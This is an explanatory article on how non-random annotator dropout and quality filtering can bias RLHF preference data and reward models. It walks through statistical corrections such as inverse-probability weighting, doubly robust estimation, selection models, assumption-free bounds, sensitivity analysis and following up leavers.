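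For most commercial datasets, outsiders can't study which annotators join, stay or leave. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that companies seldom publish which tasks each annotator received or what material the annotator had seen before, and that even annotator identifiers are not reliably available. Without identifiers, outsiders can't tell whether two comparisons came from the same person, let alone who left.

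### Accepting and finishing a task

Published dropout rates depend heavily on the stage at which researchers start counting. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, reports unusually complete figures.

| Stage reached | People |
|---|---|
| Accepted the study on Prolific | 1,082 |
| Entered the survey | 890 |
| Passed the first attention check | 870 |
| Finished | 684 |
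| Included in the analysis | 616 |

The paper gives an attrition rate of 29%, counting from the first attention check, but the rate is 43% counting from acceptance. Nobody knows how many people saw the advertisement and ignored it.

*The AI's Poker Face* attributes most participant dropout to technical difficulties and judges it largely random, partly because dropout did not differ significantly between the experiment's four conditions. Similar dropout makes the conditions easier to compare, but it is weak evidence that the remaining participants are representative. If talking aloud to a machine put off people who distrust AI, they could leave every condition at the same rate, and the remaining participants would be too trusting in all four.

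Other recent experiments with AI lost fewer people. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested conversations about conspiracy theories, just under 3% of those who began the treatment left before giving a final rating. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), attrition was between 6% and 8%, depending on the condition. Low attrition limits the possible error, because losing 3% of people can shift a measured share by at most three percentage points.

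Longer or harder instructions can make people leave before they judge anything. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 91 of 840 participants dropped out, most of them on the pages that briefed them for the task. In the two groups whose briefing taught misinformation strategies, 25 and 17 people left at that point, compared with 10 or 11 in each of the other groups. According to the paper, those who finished these briefings may have been more patient or motivated. Long annotation guidelines could likewise select for patient annotators, who may be happier to read long answers.

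These losses are also difficult to study because Prolific hides the demographics of anyone who withdraws from a study by returning it. Of the 91 people who left, 86 did so this way, so the researchers could not use demographics to narrow down how much the dropouts might have changed the results. A developer who relies on Prolific's records would have the same problem when comparing people who leave with those who stay.

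PRISM asked for demographics in its opening survey, so they are available even for the 106 people, 7% of the total, who completed the survey but contributed no usable comparisons. These people also described how they wanted an AI model to behave, so researchers could check whether they wanted something different from everyone else.

Dropout can depend directly on the opinion under study. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that people often quit online experiments and that dropout rates varied systematically between conditions. Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less* describes one of their examples, in which some participants had to justify their views on gun control in writing. Of these participants, 36% dropped out, most of them opponents of gun control, while nobody dropped out of the group that had nothing to write.

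Among the people who remained, defending one's views seemed to increase support for gun control. If half of all participants had opposed gun control at the start, but three-quarters of those who later quit had opposed it, support among those who finished would have been 64% instead of 50% without anyone changing their mind.

The example matters for preference data because annotation tasks often require writing too. PRISM's annotators wrote an average of 29 words of feedback on each conversation. In a separate experiment, Zhou and Fishbach halved dropout with two simple instructions, one of which stressed the importance of not quitting midway.

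### Returning two years later

The best evidence on preference annotators comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM. In September 2025, almost two years after the original study, 530 of the 1,500 participants came back to talk with four new models and judge them. The other 970 may have left Prolific, missed the invitation or decided against another session. The published counts make it possible to work out who came back.

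| Age in 2023 | In PRISM | Returned | Share returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 297 | 79 | 27% |
| 25–34 | 454 | 141 | 31% |
| 35–44 | 237 | 91 | 38% |
| 45–54 | 208 | 79 | 38% |
| 55–64 | 197 | 96 | 49% |
| 65 and over | 106 | 44 | 42% |
| Everyone | 1,500 | 530 | 35% |

People aged 55 to 64 were almost twice as likely to return as those under 25. Similarly, 46% of retired people returned, but only 28% of students did. Return rates by region of birth ranged from 23% for Asia to 42% for Africa, though the Asian group was small.

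Broad demographic categories can hide dropout in smaller groups. People with a degree returned at almost the same rate as people without one (36% compared with 34%), but only five of the 43 people who had not completed secondary school came back. A developer who raked on whether people had a degree would not see that most of this group had left.

Attrition also brought the sample's age distribution closer to that of all adults, because the share under 35 fell from 50% to 42%. Raking the returners to that distribution would therefore need less extreme weights than raking the original sample. A developer who looked only at age might conclude that losing two-thirds of the annotators had made the pool more representative.

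The annotators who returned also tended to have less experience with AI, which no census records. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that about 7% of the full PRISM sample used language models every day. Among those who later returned, 5.3% (28 people) had been daily users in 2023. This means about a quarter of the daily users came back, compared with 36% of everyone else. In the full sample, 28% had called themselves very familiar with language models, compared with 25% of the returners.

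Age may explain part of the fall in daily users' share of the sample, because younger people returned less often and may have used AI more. But it probably doesn't explain all of it. The share fell by about a quarter, and would have fallen by only about 17% if every daily user had been under 35 and had returned at that age group's average rate. Chance could account for the rest, since a gap based on 28 people is close to what random variation might produce.

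The gap also doesn't prove that attrition made the sample worse. Prolific members have more experience with AI than the public, so losing heavy users may bring the pool closer to the general population. That loss would be a problem for a developer whose target population is people who use AI every day. In either case, raking on age and education wouldn't control the share of heavy users.

AI use would also be hard to rake on because it changes quickly. Among the same 530 people, daily use rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, while the share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. A target figure from even a year earlier could be badly wrong. What people wanted from AI changed less. When the returners were shown the instructions they had written in 2023 for an ideal AI model, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Old preference data may therefore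 stay useful for longer than old figures on AI use, although Kirk and colleagues could not ask the people who left.

These figures do not measure whether the people who left preferred different responses. A direct test would compare the 2023 ratings of people who returned with those of people who did not, within groups of similar age and education. The data exist, since PRISM-X links its participants to their original profiles and 866 people who rated responses in 2023 did not return. No published study appears to have made the comparison.

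*Exploring Indicators of Developers' Sentiment Perceptions in Student Software Projects* (2026) made a similar comparison with 81 participants, who could label the sentiment of text in up to four rounds. Of these, 48 completed only one round. The one clear difference that remained after correction for multiple tests was that these 48 had given more negative labels in their first round than the others had. The sample was small, and some of the 48 had joined late and so had fewer chances to return. Even so, the labels helped to predict who came back, and demographic weights can miss this kind of attrition.

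Attrition also complicates PRISM-X's main result. Returners preferred models trained on PRISM's data to the generic model those models were built from. When shown one response from each of four models, they chose the model trained on everyone's pooled preferences 28.5% of the time and the generic model 22.0%. The training data came from the whole PRISM pool, but only returners judged the models. If people poorly served by training on pooled preferences were less willing to return, the evaluation would make the pooled model look better than it was.

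### Removal by quality filters

A developer can also cause attrition by removing people who were willing to stay. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) excluded 151 of its 972 initial judgements (16%) for incomplete responses, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Ten participants repeated some judgements three days later. Their milder preferences proved inconsistent, so the researchers tested models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better". This makes the test data cleaner but gives less influence to people who rarely use the ends of a scale.

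There are good reasons to filter out inconsistent answers, since a reward model can learn little about anyone's values from them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a PRISM annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. An annotator in a different dataset gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

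But careless people may not be the only ones a filter removes. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 Prolific members each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and gave each annotator $a$ an inconsistency score for each theme $t$:

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance in random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

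Each random set contains as many prompts as the theme. A score well below 1 means the annotator rated prompts on the same theme more alike than randomly selected prompts. A score near 1 means the theme made little difference.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Annotators' inconsistency correlated with their average harm rating at −0.65. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the average rating by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the groups. A model trained on the remaining ratings would learn a stricter standard of harm than the full pool of annotators applied.

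Filtering out inconsistent annotators appears to have changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for about 11% of prompts in Ghafouri and colleagues' study, rather than the 18.6% they report. Their appendix shows that, in simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to combine the two counts.

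Verdicts on ordinary prompts would probably flip less often. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) chose borderline prompts for *PluriHarms*, aiming for 64% to fall in the middle three of eleven harm levels. A small change in the panel can easily reverse a close verdict, but almost any panel would agree that a request for tomorrow's weather is harmless.

The inconsistency score may also penalise careful judgement, because prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous. An annotator who distinguishes a worried parent's question about self-harm from a request for methods will have a higher variance within the theme, and so a higher score, than one who rates every self-harm prompt 90. Some of the permissive annotators might therefore have been answering at random, while others were judging each prompt on its merits. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on their score would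 improve a reward model.

Raking would leave most of the 6.6-point shift towards stricter ratings in place, because the annotators who passed a consistency filter would have roughly the same demographics as those who failed it. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency from age, sex, ethnicity, education, income, politics and psychological traits, and found little or no relationship, though their sample of about 100 people could be too small to detect weak ones.

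## Detecting and correcting non-random attrition

Two very different histories can leave a developer with the same final dataset. In the 40%/80% case, half of the 1,000 recruits preferred the cautious answer, but only a third of the 600 stayers did. The developer would hold the same 600 records if a third of all recruits had preferred that answer and 40% of them had left by chance. The share of recruits who prefer the cautious answer is

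$$P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 \mid R=1)\,P(R=1) + P(Y=1 \mid R=0)\,P(R=0)$$

and the stayers' records contain nothing about $P(Y=1 \mid R=0)$, the share among leavers. No reweighting of the stayers can identify the leavers' preferences without an added assumption or new data. Horowitz and Manski (1995) make the same point about surveys in general. Except in special cases, a single figure for the population requires an assumption about the missing answers that nobody can test.

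### Using the leavers' early answers

The developer often has some data on annotators who dropped out, because many of them judged a few responses before leaving. Suppose every recruit chooses between a cautious answer and a direct one in the first session, and this choice matches their usual preference 80% of the time. In the 40%/80% case, 65% of those who later left would have picked the cautious answer, compared with 40% of those who stayed. If a gap like this appears among people of the same age and education, attrition is not random within the demographic cells.

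The developer can then estimate each annotator's probability of staying, $\hat q_i$, from their demographics $X_i$ and early answers $F_i$. The usual tool is logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{\hat q_i}{1-\hat q_i} = a + b^\top X_i + c^\top F_i, \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{\hat q_i}$$

Each stayer gets a starting weight $d_i$ equal to one divided by their chance of staying, so someone with a 50% chance counts as two recruits. In the example, 48% of the people who first picked the cautious answer stay and 72% of the others do, which gives weights of 2.08 and 1.39. The developer then rakes from these weights instead of from 1. Raking keeps the ratio between the two weights within each demographic cell. The final weights enter the reward model's loss in the usual way.

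This method assumes that dropping out is unrelated to preference among annotators with the same demographics and early answers. The next table shows what happens when the early answers measure preference imperfectly.

| What the staying model includes | Estimated share preferring the cautious answer |
|---|---|
| Demographics only | 33.3% |
| One early comparison | 38.9% |
| The majority choice in five early comparisons | 46.0% |
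| The settled preference, measured without error | 50.0% |

Using one comparison removes only a third of the error in this example, because people leave based on their settled preference and a single choice is a noisy sign of it. A first session with several comparisons per topic is therefore more useful. The developer should also give everyone the same pairs, because if people wrote their own prompts, differences in their tastes would be hard to separate from differences in their subjects. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche subjects, get answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people do.

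Early answers can also serve as a raking margin. The developer rakes all the recruits to the population, calculates the weighted share who picked the cautious answer, and uses that share as an extra margin when raking the annotators who stayed. The developer can do the same with AI use, which would help if daily users left more often than others. Margins taken from the recruits correct only for losses after recruitment. To correct for who joined, the developer would need a current population figure, which may exist for AI use but not for choices between two particular answers.

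The training data should also include the comparisons that leavers made before dropping out. If the loss averages over each annotator's comparisons, a leaver who judged five pairs counts as much as a stayer who judged fifty. Staying weights are then needed only for the later rounds, which the leavers missed.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) used inverse-probability weighting to train recommender systems on ratings that users had supplied selectively. When the method is applied to preference data, the model that estimates each annotator's probability of staying is separate from the reward model, so a developer can improve the first model without changing the reward model's training code.

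The method fails when everyone in a group has dropped out. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a review of methods that combine a few human labels with many machine predictions, uses the term positivity for the requirement that every subgroup have a real chance of supplying labels. The paper on *balance* gives an extreme example, in which researchers want to describe North America but survey only the United States. No weights would make that sample represent Canadians. Likewise, if everyone who chose the cautious answer five times out of five has left, no weights can recover their views. If two or three remain, weights can be computed, but they are very large.

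### Doubly robust estimation

The staying model may be wrong, and doubly robust estimation adds a second model as insurance. This second model predicts $\hat m_i$, the probability that recruit $i$ prefers the cautious answer, from the same demographics and early answers. With $n$ recruits, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m_i + \frac{R_i}{\hat q_i}\,(Y_i - \hat m_i)\right]$$

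The first term predicts preferences for everyone, including leavers. The second compares those predictions with the stayers' actual preferences and gives more weight to the errors for stayers who resemble leavers. If the predictions are right on average for each kind of person, these errors average to zero, and mistakes in the estimated staying probabilities $\hat q_i$ don't bias the result. If the staying probabilities are right, the second term corrects for the prediction errors, however large.

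Suppose the early answers record settled preferences without error. With the correct staying probabilities of 40% and 80% but a useless prediction of 33.3% for everyone, the first term is 33.3% and the correction adds 16.7 points, so the estimate is 50%. With perfect predictions but an incorrect staying probability of 60% for everyone, the first term is 50% and the correction is zero. When both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 33.3%.

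In reward-model training, the same idea replaces each recorded choice with a target

$$t_i = \hat m_i + \frac{R_i}{\hat q_i}(Y_i - \hat m_i)$$

and uses it in place of $\hat p$ in the loss given earlier for MRP, where A is now the cautious answer. Leavers now contribute through their predictions. The difficulty is that a target can fall outside the range from zero to one. A stayer who prefers A, with a predicted probability of 60% and a staying probability of 40%, has a target of 1.6. On that comparison alone, the loss would keep falling for ever as the score gap grew. Averaging the targets over many recruits usually brings them back into range, so the method suits pairs that many people were due to judge better than it suits PRISM's one-judge conversations.

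In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) use a doubly robust estimator to rank language models when many pairs of answers have no human judgement. They fit the estimator's two models on some parts of the data and apply them to another, which is called cross-fitting and prevents a flexible model from being tested on examples it has memorised. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, their 95% confidence intervals for the Borda scores contained the true value 94% of the time, compared with 17% for intervals based on predictions alone.

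That work concerns missing comparisons rather than missing people, and it assumes that comparisons are missing at random. Frauen and colleagues state that debiasing alone can't remove the error if that assumption fails. The assumption is easier to defend in studies such as *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), where the researchers choose which items to label and so control the probabilities, than when annotators decide for themselves whether to leave. Double robustness protects against a badly specified model but not against a cause of leaving that neither model includes.

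*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that works if either the preference model or the reference policy (the starting language model's probabilities) is right. The method does not address attrition, though the term "doubly robust" could suggest otherwise.

### Selection models and randomised pay

A selection model allows staying to depend on preference directly. James Heckman's version, published in 1979, has one equation for each. For a yes-or-no preference they are

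$$R_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \gamma^\top X_i + \delta B_i + u_i > 0, \qquad Y_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \beta^\top X_i + v_i > 0$$

Here $B_i$ is something that affects staying but not preference, such as a bonus. The terms $u_i$ and $v_i$ cover everything the developer has not recorded, and the model assumes they are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. If $\rho$ is zero, the preferences of people who leave are missing at random. If it is negative, people who prefer the cautious answer are more likely to leave.

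The model needs $B_i$ because without a bonus it has more unknowns than observed figures. Within one demographic cell, the developer observes the staying rate and the share of stayers who prefer the cautious answer, but the model has three unknowns (the general tendency to stay, the general preference, and $\rho$). Giving a bonus to a random half of the recruits provides two more figures and adds only one unknown, $\delta$, so there are four of each. Software can produce an answer without a bonus by assuming that demographic effects are additive, but the answer then depends on the assumed form of the equations.

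Suppose higher pay raises the share of annotators who stay from 40% to 46% among those who prefer the cautious answer and from 80% to 84% among the others.

| | Share of recruits | Prefer the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at standard pay | 60% | 33.3% |
| Stay at higher pay | 65% | 35.4% |
| Stay only at higher pay | 5% | 60.0% |

The developer assigned pay at random, so both pay groups started with the same preferences, apart from chance differences. A difference between the annotators who stayed in each group is therefore evidence of non-random attrition. Subtraction gives the last row, where the extra 5% of recruits includes 3% who prefer the cautious answer.

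The developer has to extrapolate to estimate everyone else's preferences. If all the recruits were ranked from most to least willing to stay, 33.3% of the first 60% would prefer the cautious answer, as would 60% of the next 5%. If this share rises linearly through the midpoints of these two groups, it averages 49.7% across all the recruits, which is very close to the truth. The developer could use that figure as a raking margin for caution, which would give stayers who prefer the cautious answer about twice the weight of other stayers.

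However, a developer would need about 8,400 stayers in each pay group to have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point difference between them. A bonus that changed more people's decisions would make the test more powerful. The test also requires that the bonus not change annotators' judgements, but it might if better-paid annotators read more carefully.

In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tested these methods on a survey whose results they could check against government records. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults, most of them online, to answer questions about work during the COVID-19 lockdown. The invitations offered randomly chosen odds, from zero to 10%, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. The records showed the earnings and employment of everyone invited, whether or not they took part.

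Better odds raised participation from about 46% to 52% but made the sample less representative. Before the lockdown, participants who were offered no incentive had earned $570 a month more than the population, while those offered the best odds had earned $930 more. Reweighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling often increased the error. In the group with the best odds, reweighting raised the overestimate of job losses from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. The people the incentive attracted did not differ significantly from other participants on those four variables, but 32% of them had lost their jobs or been furloughed, compared with 3% of the people who would have taken part anyway.

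Selection models also did badly. Before the lockdown, 57% of the population had a job, but the estimate was 77% with straight-line extrapolation and 83% with Heckman's model.

Dutz and colleagues suggest that some nonparticipants saw the invitation and decided it wasn't worth their time, while others never saw it. The incentive brought in people who had been earning more than existing participants, and reminders brought in people who had been earning less. Extrapolating from the first group to the second therefore gave the wrong answer. A model that used both the incentives and the timing of the reminders came closer to the truth. Annotators who quit over pay may likewise have little in common with those who missed an email, and researchers who offer a bonus learn only about the people whom money can persuade.

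### Bounds without assumptions

Instead of guessing the leavers' preferences, a developer can consider every possibility. If a fraction $q$ of recruits stay and a share $m^{\text{stay}}$ of the stayers prefer the cautious answer, then

$$q\,m^{\text{stay}} \;\le\; P(Y=1) \;\le\; q\,m^{\text{stay}} + (1-q)$$

The lower limit on the share of people who prefer an answer assumes that no leaver prefers it, and the upper limit assumes that all leavers do. In the 40%/80% case, 60% stay and 33.3% of them prefer the cautious answer, so the true share lies between 20% and 60%. The calculation requires only the number of recruits and the stayers' answers.

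The statistician William Cochran used such bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were usually very wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The economist Charles Manski revived them. In *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse* (2016), he argues that government agencies could publish intervals that assume nothing about the missing answers.

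The width of the interval equals the share of people who left, so collecting more data from the stayers doesn't narrow it. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, derive a margin that combines this uncertainty with chance variation. For $N$ stayers it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{q^2}{N} + (1-q)^2}$$

and it goes with an estimate at the middle of the interval, here 40%. With 600 stayers the margin is 20.04 percentage points, and with 60,000 it is 20.00. The midpoint can be wrong by at most 20 points, apart from chance variation, whereas the stayers' own figure of 33.3% could be wrong by nearly 27.

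These bounds describe only the recruits. Dominitz and Manski apply their method to a 2024 presidential poll by the *New York Times* and Siena College, which reached 1,532 voters after calling more than 113,000. The poll reported a margin of error of 2.8 points, but the total margin by the formula above is 49 points, so the poll establishes almost nothing without an assumption about the people who didn't respond. Bounds that included everyone who never joined an annotation platform would also establish almost nothing without an assumption about those people.

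For a reward model, the interval from 20% to 60% corresponds to a score gap between −1.39 and +0.41, so the data don't determine which answer should score higher. If 60% of recruits stay, the bounds can determine the ranking only if at least 83% of the stayers agree. Kirk and colleagues brought back 35% of PRISM's participants for PRISM-X, and at that rate the bounds would not determine the ranking even if every stayer agreed.

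A cautious developer could train against the worst case by choosing the score gap that minimizes the largest loss possible for any true share in the interval. If the interval includes 50%, the two answers get equal scores. Otherwise, the gap is the one that fits the end of the interval nearest to 50%. This prevents reinforcement learning from magnifying a difference that attrition may have created, but it also discards real preferences wherever the interval is wide.

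Bounds can also show when a raked estimate depends on an assumption. In the earlier example where raking did harm, 200 of 667 older non-graduates stayed, and 80% of those 200 preferred response A. If no other cell lost anyone, the share of the population that prefers A lies between 46% and 76%. The raked estimate of 69.6% and the true figure of 52.5% are both consistent with the data.

Extra assumptions narrow the interval. If the developer assumes that annotators who leave like cautious answers at least as much as those who stay, the lower limit rises from 20% to 33.3%. But results from Dutz and colleagues are a reason to be careful with such assumptions. Their assumption-free bounds for employment before the lockdown were 30% to 83%, which included the true figure of 57%. When they assumed that nonparticipants differed from participants in the direction they inferred from the incentives,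 the intervals became much narrower and missed the true value for all six outcomes they studied.

### Sensitivity analysis

A middle course between making a single assumption about the leavers and making none is to find how different they would have to be to change the result. One way is to set the leavers' odds of preferring the cautious answer to $k$ times the stayers' odds, which are 1 to 2 in the 40%/80% case. The table shows the results for several values of $k$. The last column gives the share of cautious answers after reinforcement learning with $\beta=0.1$ from an even start.

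| $k$ | Leavers who prefer cautious | All recruits | Reward gap | Cautious answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33.3% | −0.69 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 40.0% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 3 | 60% | 44.0% | −0.24 | 8% |
| 6 | 75% | 50.0% | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 53.3% | +0.13 | 79% |

The ranking reverses only if the multiple is above six. The true multiple here is six, because 300 of the 400 annotators who dropped out preferred the cautious answer. The population is therefore exactly tied.

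Some rankings are much easier to reverse than others. If 45% of stayers preferred the cautious answer, a multiple of about 1.7 would reverse the ranking, whereas if 20% did, it would take a multiple of 76. A developer can calculate this threshold for every pair that many annotators judged and see which rankings depend on who left.

This approach is a pattern-mixture model, which describes the preferences of stayers and leavers separately, then combines them in proportion to their numbers. A selection model instead starts from everyone's preferences and describes how these affect the chance of staying. The multiple can be interpreted in both models. In the selection model, people who prefer the cautious answer have odds of leaving of 60 to 40, six times the odds of 20 to 80 for everyone else.

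To see the effect on a reward model, the developer can retrain it under several multiples. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if stayer $i$ usually chooses the more cautious answer, and let $q_c$ be the staying rate in their cell. The starting weight is

$$d_i(k) = 1 + \frac{1-q_c}{q_c}\cdot\frac{k^{Y_i}}{\text{average of } k^{Y} \text{ among stayers in cell } c}$$

The 1 stands for the annotator, and the rest of the weight is the number of leavers they represent. With $k=1$, every stayer in the example gets a weight of 1.67. With $k=6$, those who prefer cautious answers get 2.5 and the others get 1.25, which are the inverses of the true staying rates. The developer rakes from these weights, trains one reward model for each value of $k$, and compares how the models score the same held-out pairs. Rankings that hold from $k=1/3$ to $k=3$, for instance, are more trustworthy than those that change at $k=1.5$.

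This procedure requires one extra training run per multiple and a decision about which trait, such as caution, might drive people away. Early answers help here as well. In the example, leavers' odds of having picked the cautious answer in the first session were 2.8 times the stayers' odds. The true multiple was higher because one early choice is a noisy measure of caution, so it would be sensible to start at 2.8 and then try larger multiples.

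Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, developed a version that doesn't require the analyst to name the trait. It compares the actual weights $w$ with the ideal weights that would also account for whatever the analyst missed:

$$\text{bias} = \rho\,\sqrt{\text{var}(Y)\,\text{var}(w)\,\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}$$

In this formula, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the error in the actual ones, and $\rho$ is the correlation between that error and the outcome. The analyst estimates the two variances from the data, then tries different values of $R^2$ and $\rho$ and plots the combinations that would overturn the result.

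Hartman and Huang also summarize the plot with a robustness value, the share of the variation in both the ideal weights and the outcome that the error must explain to overturn the result. They applied it to two October 2020 polls, which they raked on age, gender, ethnicity, education, party and religion. In Michigan, Joe Biden led by 4.6 points and the robustness value was 0.11. In North Carolina, Biden trailed by 0.4 points and the value was 0.01, so even a very weak missing variable could have changed the predicted winner.

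Hartman and Huang judge whether a missing variable could be that strong by leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the result changes. If leaving out education would not overturn the result, an unrecorded trait would have to matter more than education to do so.

That comparison can be falsely reassuring when people drop out because of the preference itself. In the 40%/80% case, the bias is large enough to hide a tie, but after raking on age and education, the robustness value for reaching a tie is about 0.43, which looks far safer than Michigan's. The error accounts for 31% of the variation in the ideal weights and 73% of the variation in preferences. Age and education explain none of the variation in preferences, so a benchmark based on them would indicate no danger.

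Hartman and Huang have a simpler method for a trait that the developer recorded in the sample but can't find in population statistics. The developer adds the trait as a raking margin, tries a range of possible population shares, and checks how much the estimate changes. In the Michigan poll, 67% of the weighted sample followed the election very closely. Varying that share from zero to 100% barely changed the estimate.

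AI use is a good candidate for this treatment. Suppose 30% of the stayers use AI every day, and 20% of those daily users prefer the cautious answer, compared with 39% of the others. Raking daily use to anything between 5% and 50% would keep the estimated share who prefer the cautious answer between 30% and 38%. That answer would remain in the minority, so uncertainty about AI use within that range could not change which answer wins, though another trait still might.

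Researchers have only begun to apply these tools to preference data. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity analysis, bounds and explicit models of missing data as a research agenda for preference learning.

### Asking the people who left

The most direct way to learn what leavers prefer is to ask some of them. In the 40%/80% case, the developer could choose 100 of the 400 leavers at random and invite them to judge a short set of pairs. If all 100 took part and 75 preferred the cautious answer, each would stand for four leavers, and the estimate for all the recruits would be

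$$\frac{200 + 4 \times 75}{1000} = 50\%$$

with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Their comparisons can go into the training data with a weight of four, before raking. The method assumes nothing about why people left, but it does require the developer to choose the 100 at random. Inviting whoever is easiest to reach would bring back the original problem.

Some of the 100 will refuse. If half do, the developer still knows nothing about half the leavers, or 20% of all recruits. Ignoring chance variation, the assumption-free interval is then about 20 points wide instead of 40. J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments, used to advise that raising the response rate in a subsample and giving it more weight would reduce bias. It changed this advice after the Norwegian study, because people who eventually respond may be unlike those who never do. A follow-up of 100 people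 with 90 replies is therefore more useful than one of 400 with 200 replies. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes a correction for non-random follow-ups that needs less data than methods based on randomised incentives.

Following up annotators who dropped out costs little compared with collecting a new dataset. Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM-X participants £12 an hour for a session that lasted 52 minutes on average, or about £10.40 each. At that rate, following up 100 leavers with a session of the same length would cost about £1,040 before platform fees. Giving them a ten-minute task at three times the hourly pay would cost £600.

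A refreshment sample is a group of new recruits who join in a later round and judge the same pairs as the stayers. It helps when the developer can't contact the leavers, and it separates attrition from real changes in opinion. If half the new recruits prefer the cautious answer and only a third of the stayers with the same demographics do, attrition is a likely cause. Practice is another, since the stayers have judged many more responses and may have changed their standards. To help distinguish the two, the developer can include some pairs from the first session and check whether individual stayers have changed their minds. The developer can train directly on the new recruits' comparisons or use their preferences as a margin when raking the stayers. This assumes that the new recruits joined in the same way as the original ones. A refreshment sample from the same platform will also share the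 platform's biases.

These corrections matter less when fewer annotators drop out. Cutting attrition from 40% to 10% would narrow the assumption-free interval from 40 points to 10. Shorter sessions are a sensible first step because they make staying depend less on patience, without changing anyone's pay. Higher pay may also help, but the Norwegian results show that more participation can come with more bias. A developer who plans to raise pay could first raise it for a random half of the annotators and compare the two groups' preferences.

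Recording why people leave also helps. An exit question with a few options, such as low pay, upsetting content, lack of time or a technical fault, takes seconds to answer. The software can also log which prompt was on the screen when someone quit. If many people leave while reading reckless medical advice, the developer knows which trait to vary in a sensitivity analysis and which leavers to follow up. Some people will close the page without answering, so these records can guide the other methods but not replace them.

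Detecting and correcting non-random attrition requires the developer to keep more information about annotators who have left. Their early answers on politics, religion or health can be as sensitive as demographics, and Eckman and colleagues note that collecting and releasing annotators' demographics already raises privacy concerns. Kirk and colleagues obtained consent to link each person's new data to their earlier profile. It is easier to ask people for permission to recontact them when they are recruited than after they have left, and the developer can store contact details separately from the judgements. Some people who leave will still refuse contact or withdraw their data. If 50 of the 1,000 recruits do so, the interval for the recruits' preferences will stay at least five percentage points wide, however well the developer follows up the rest.
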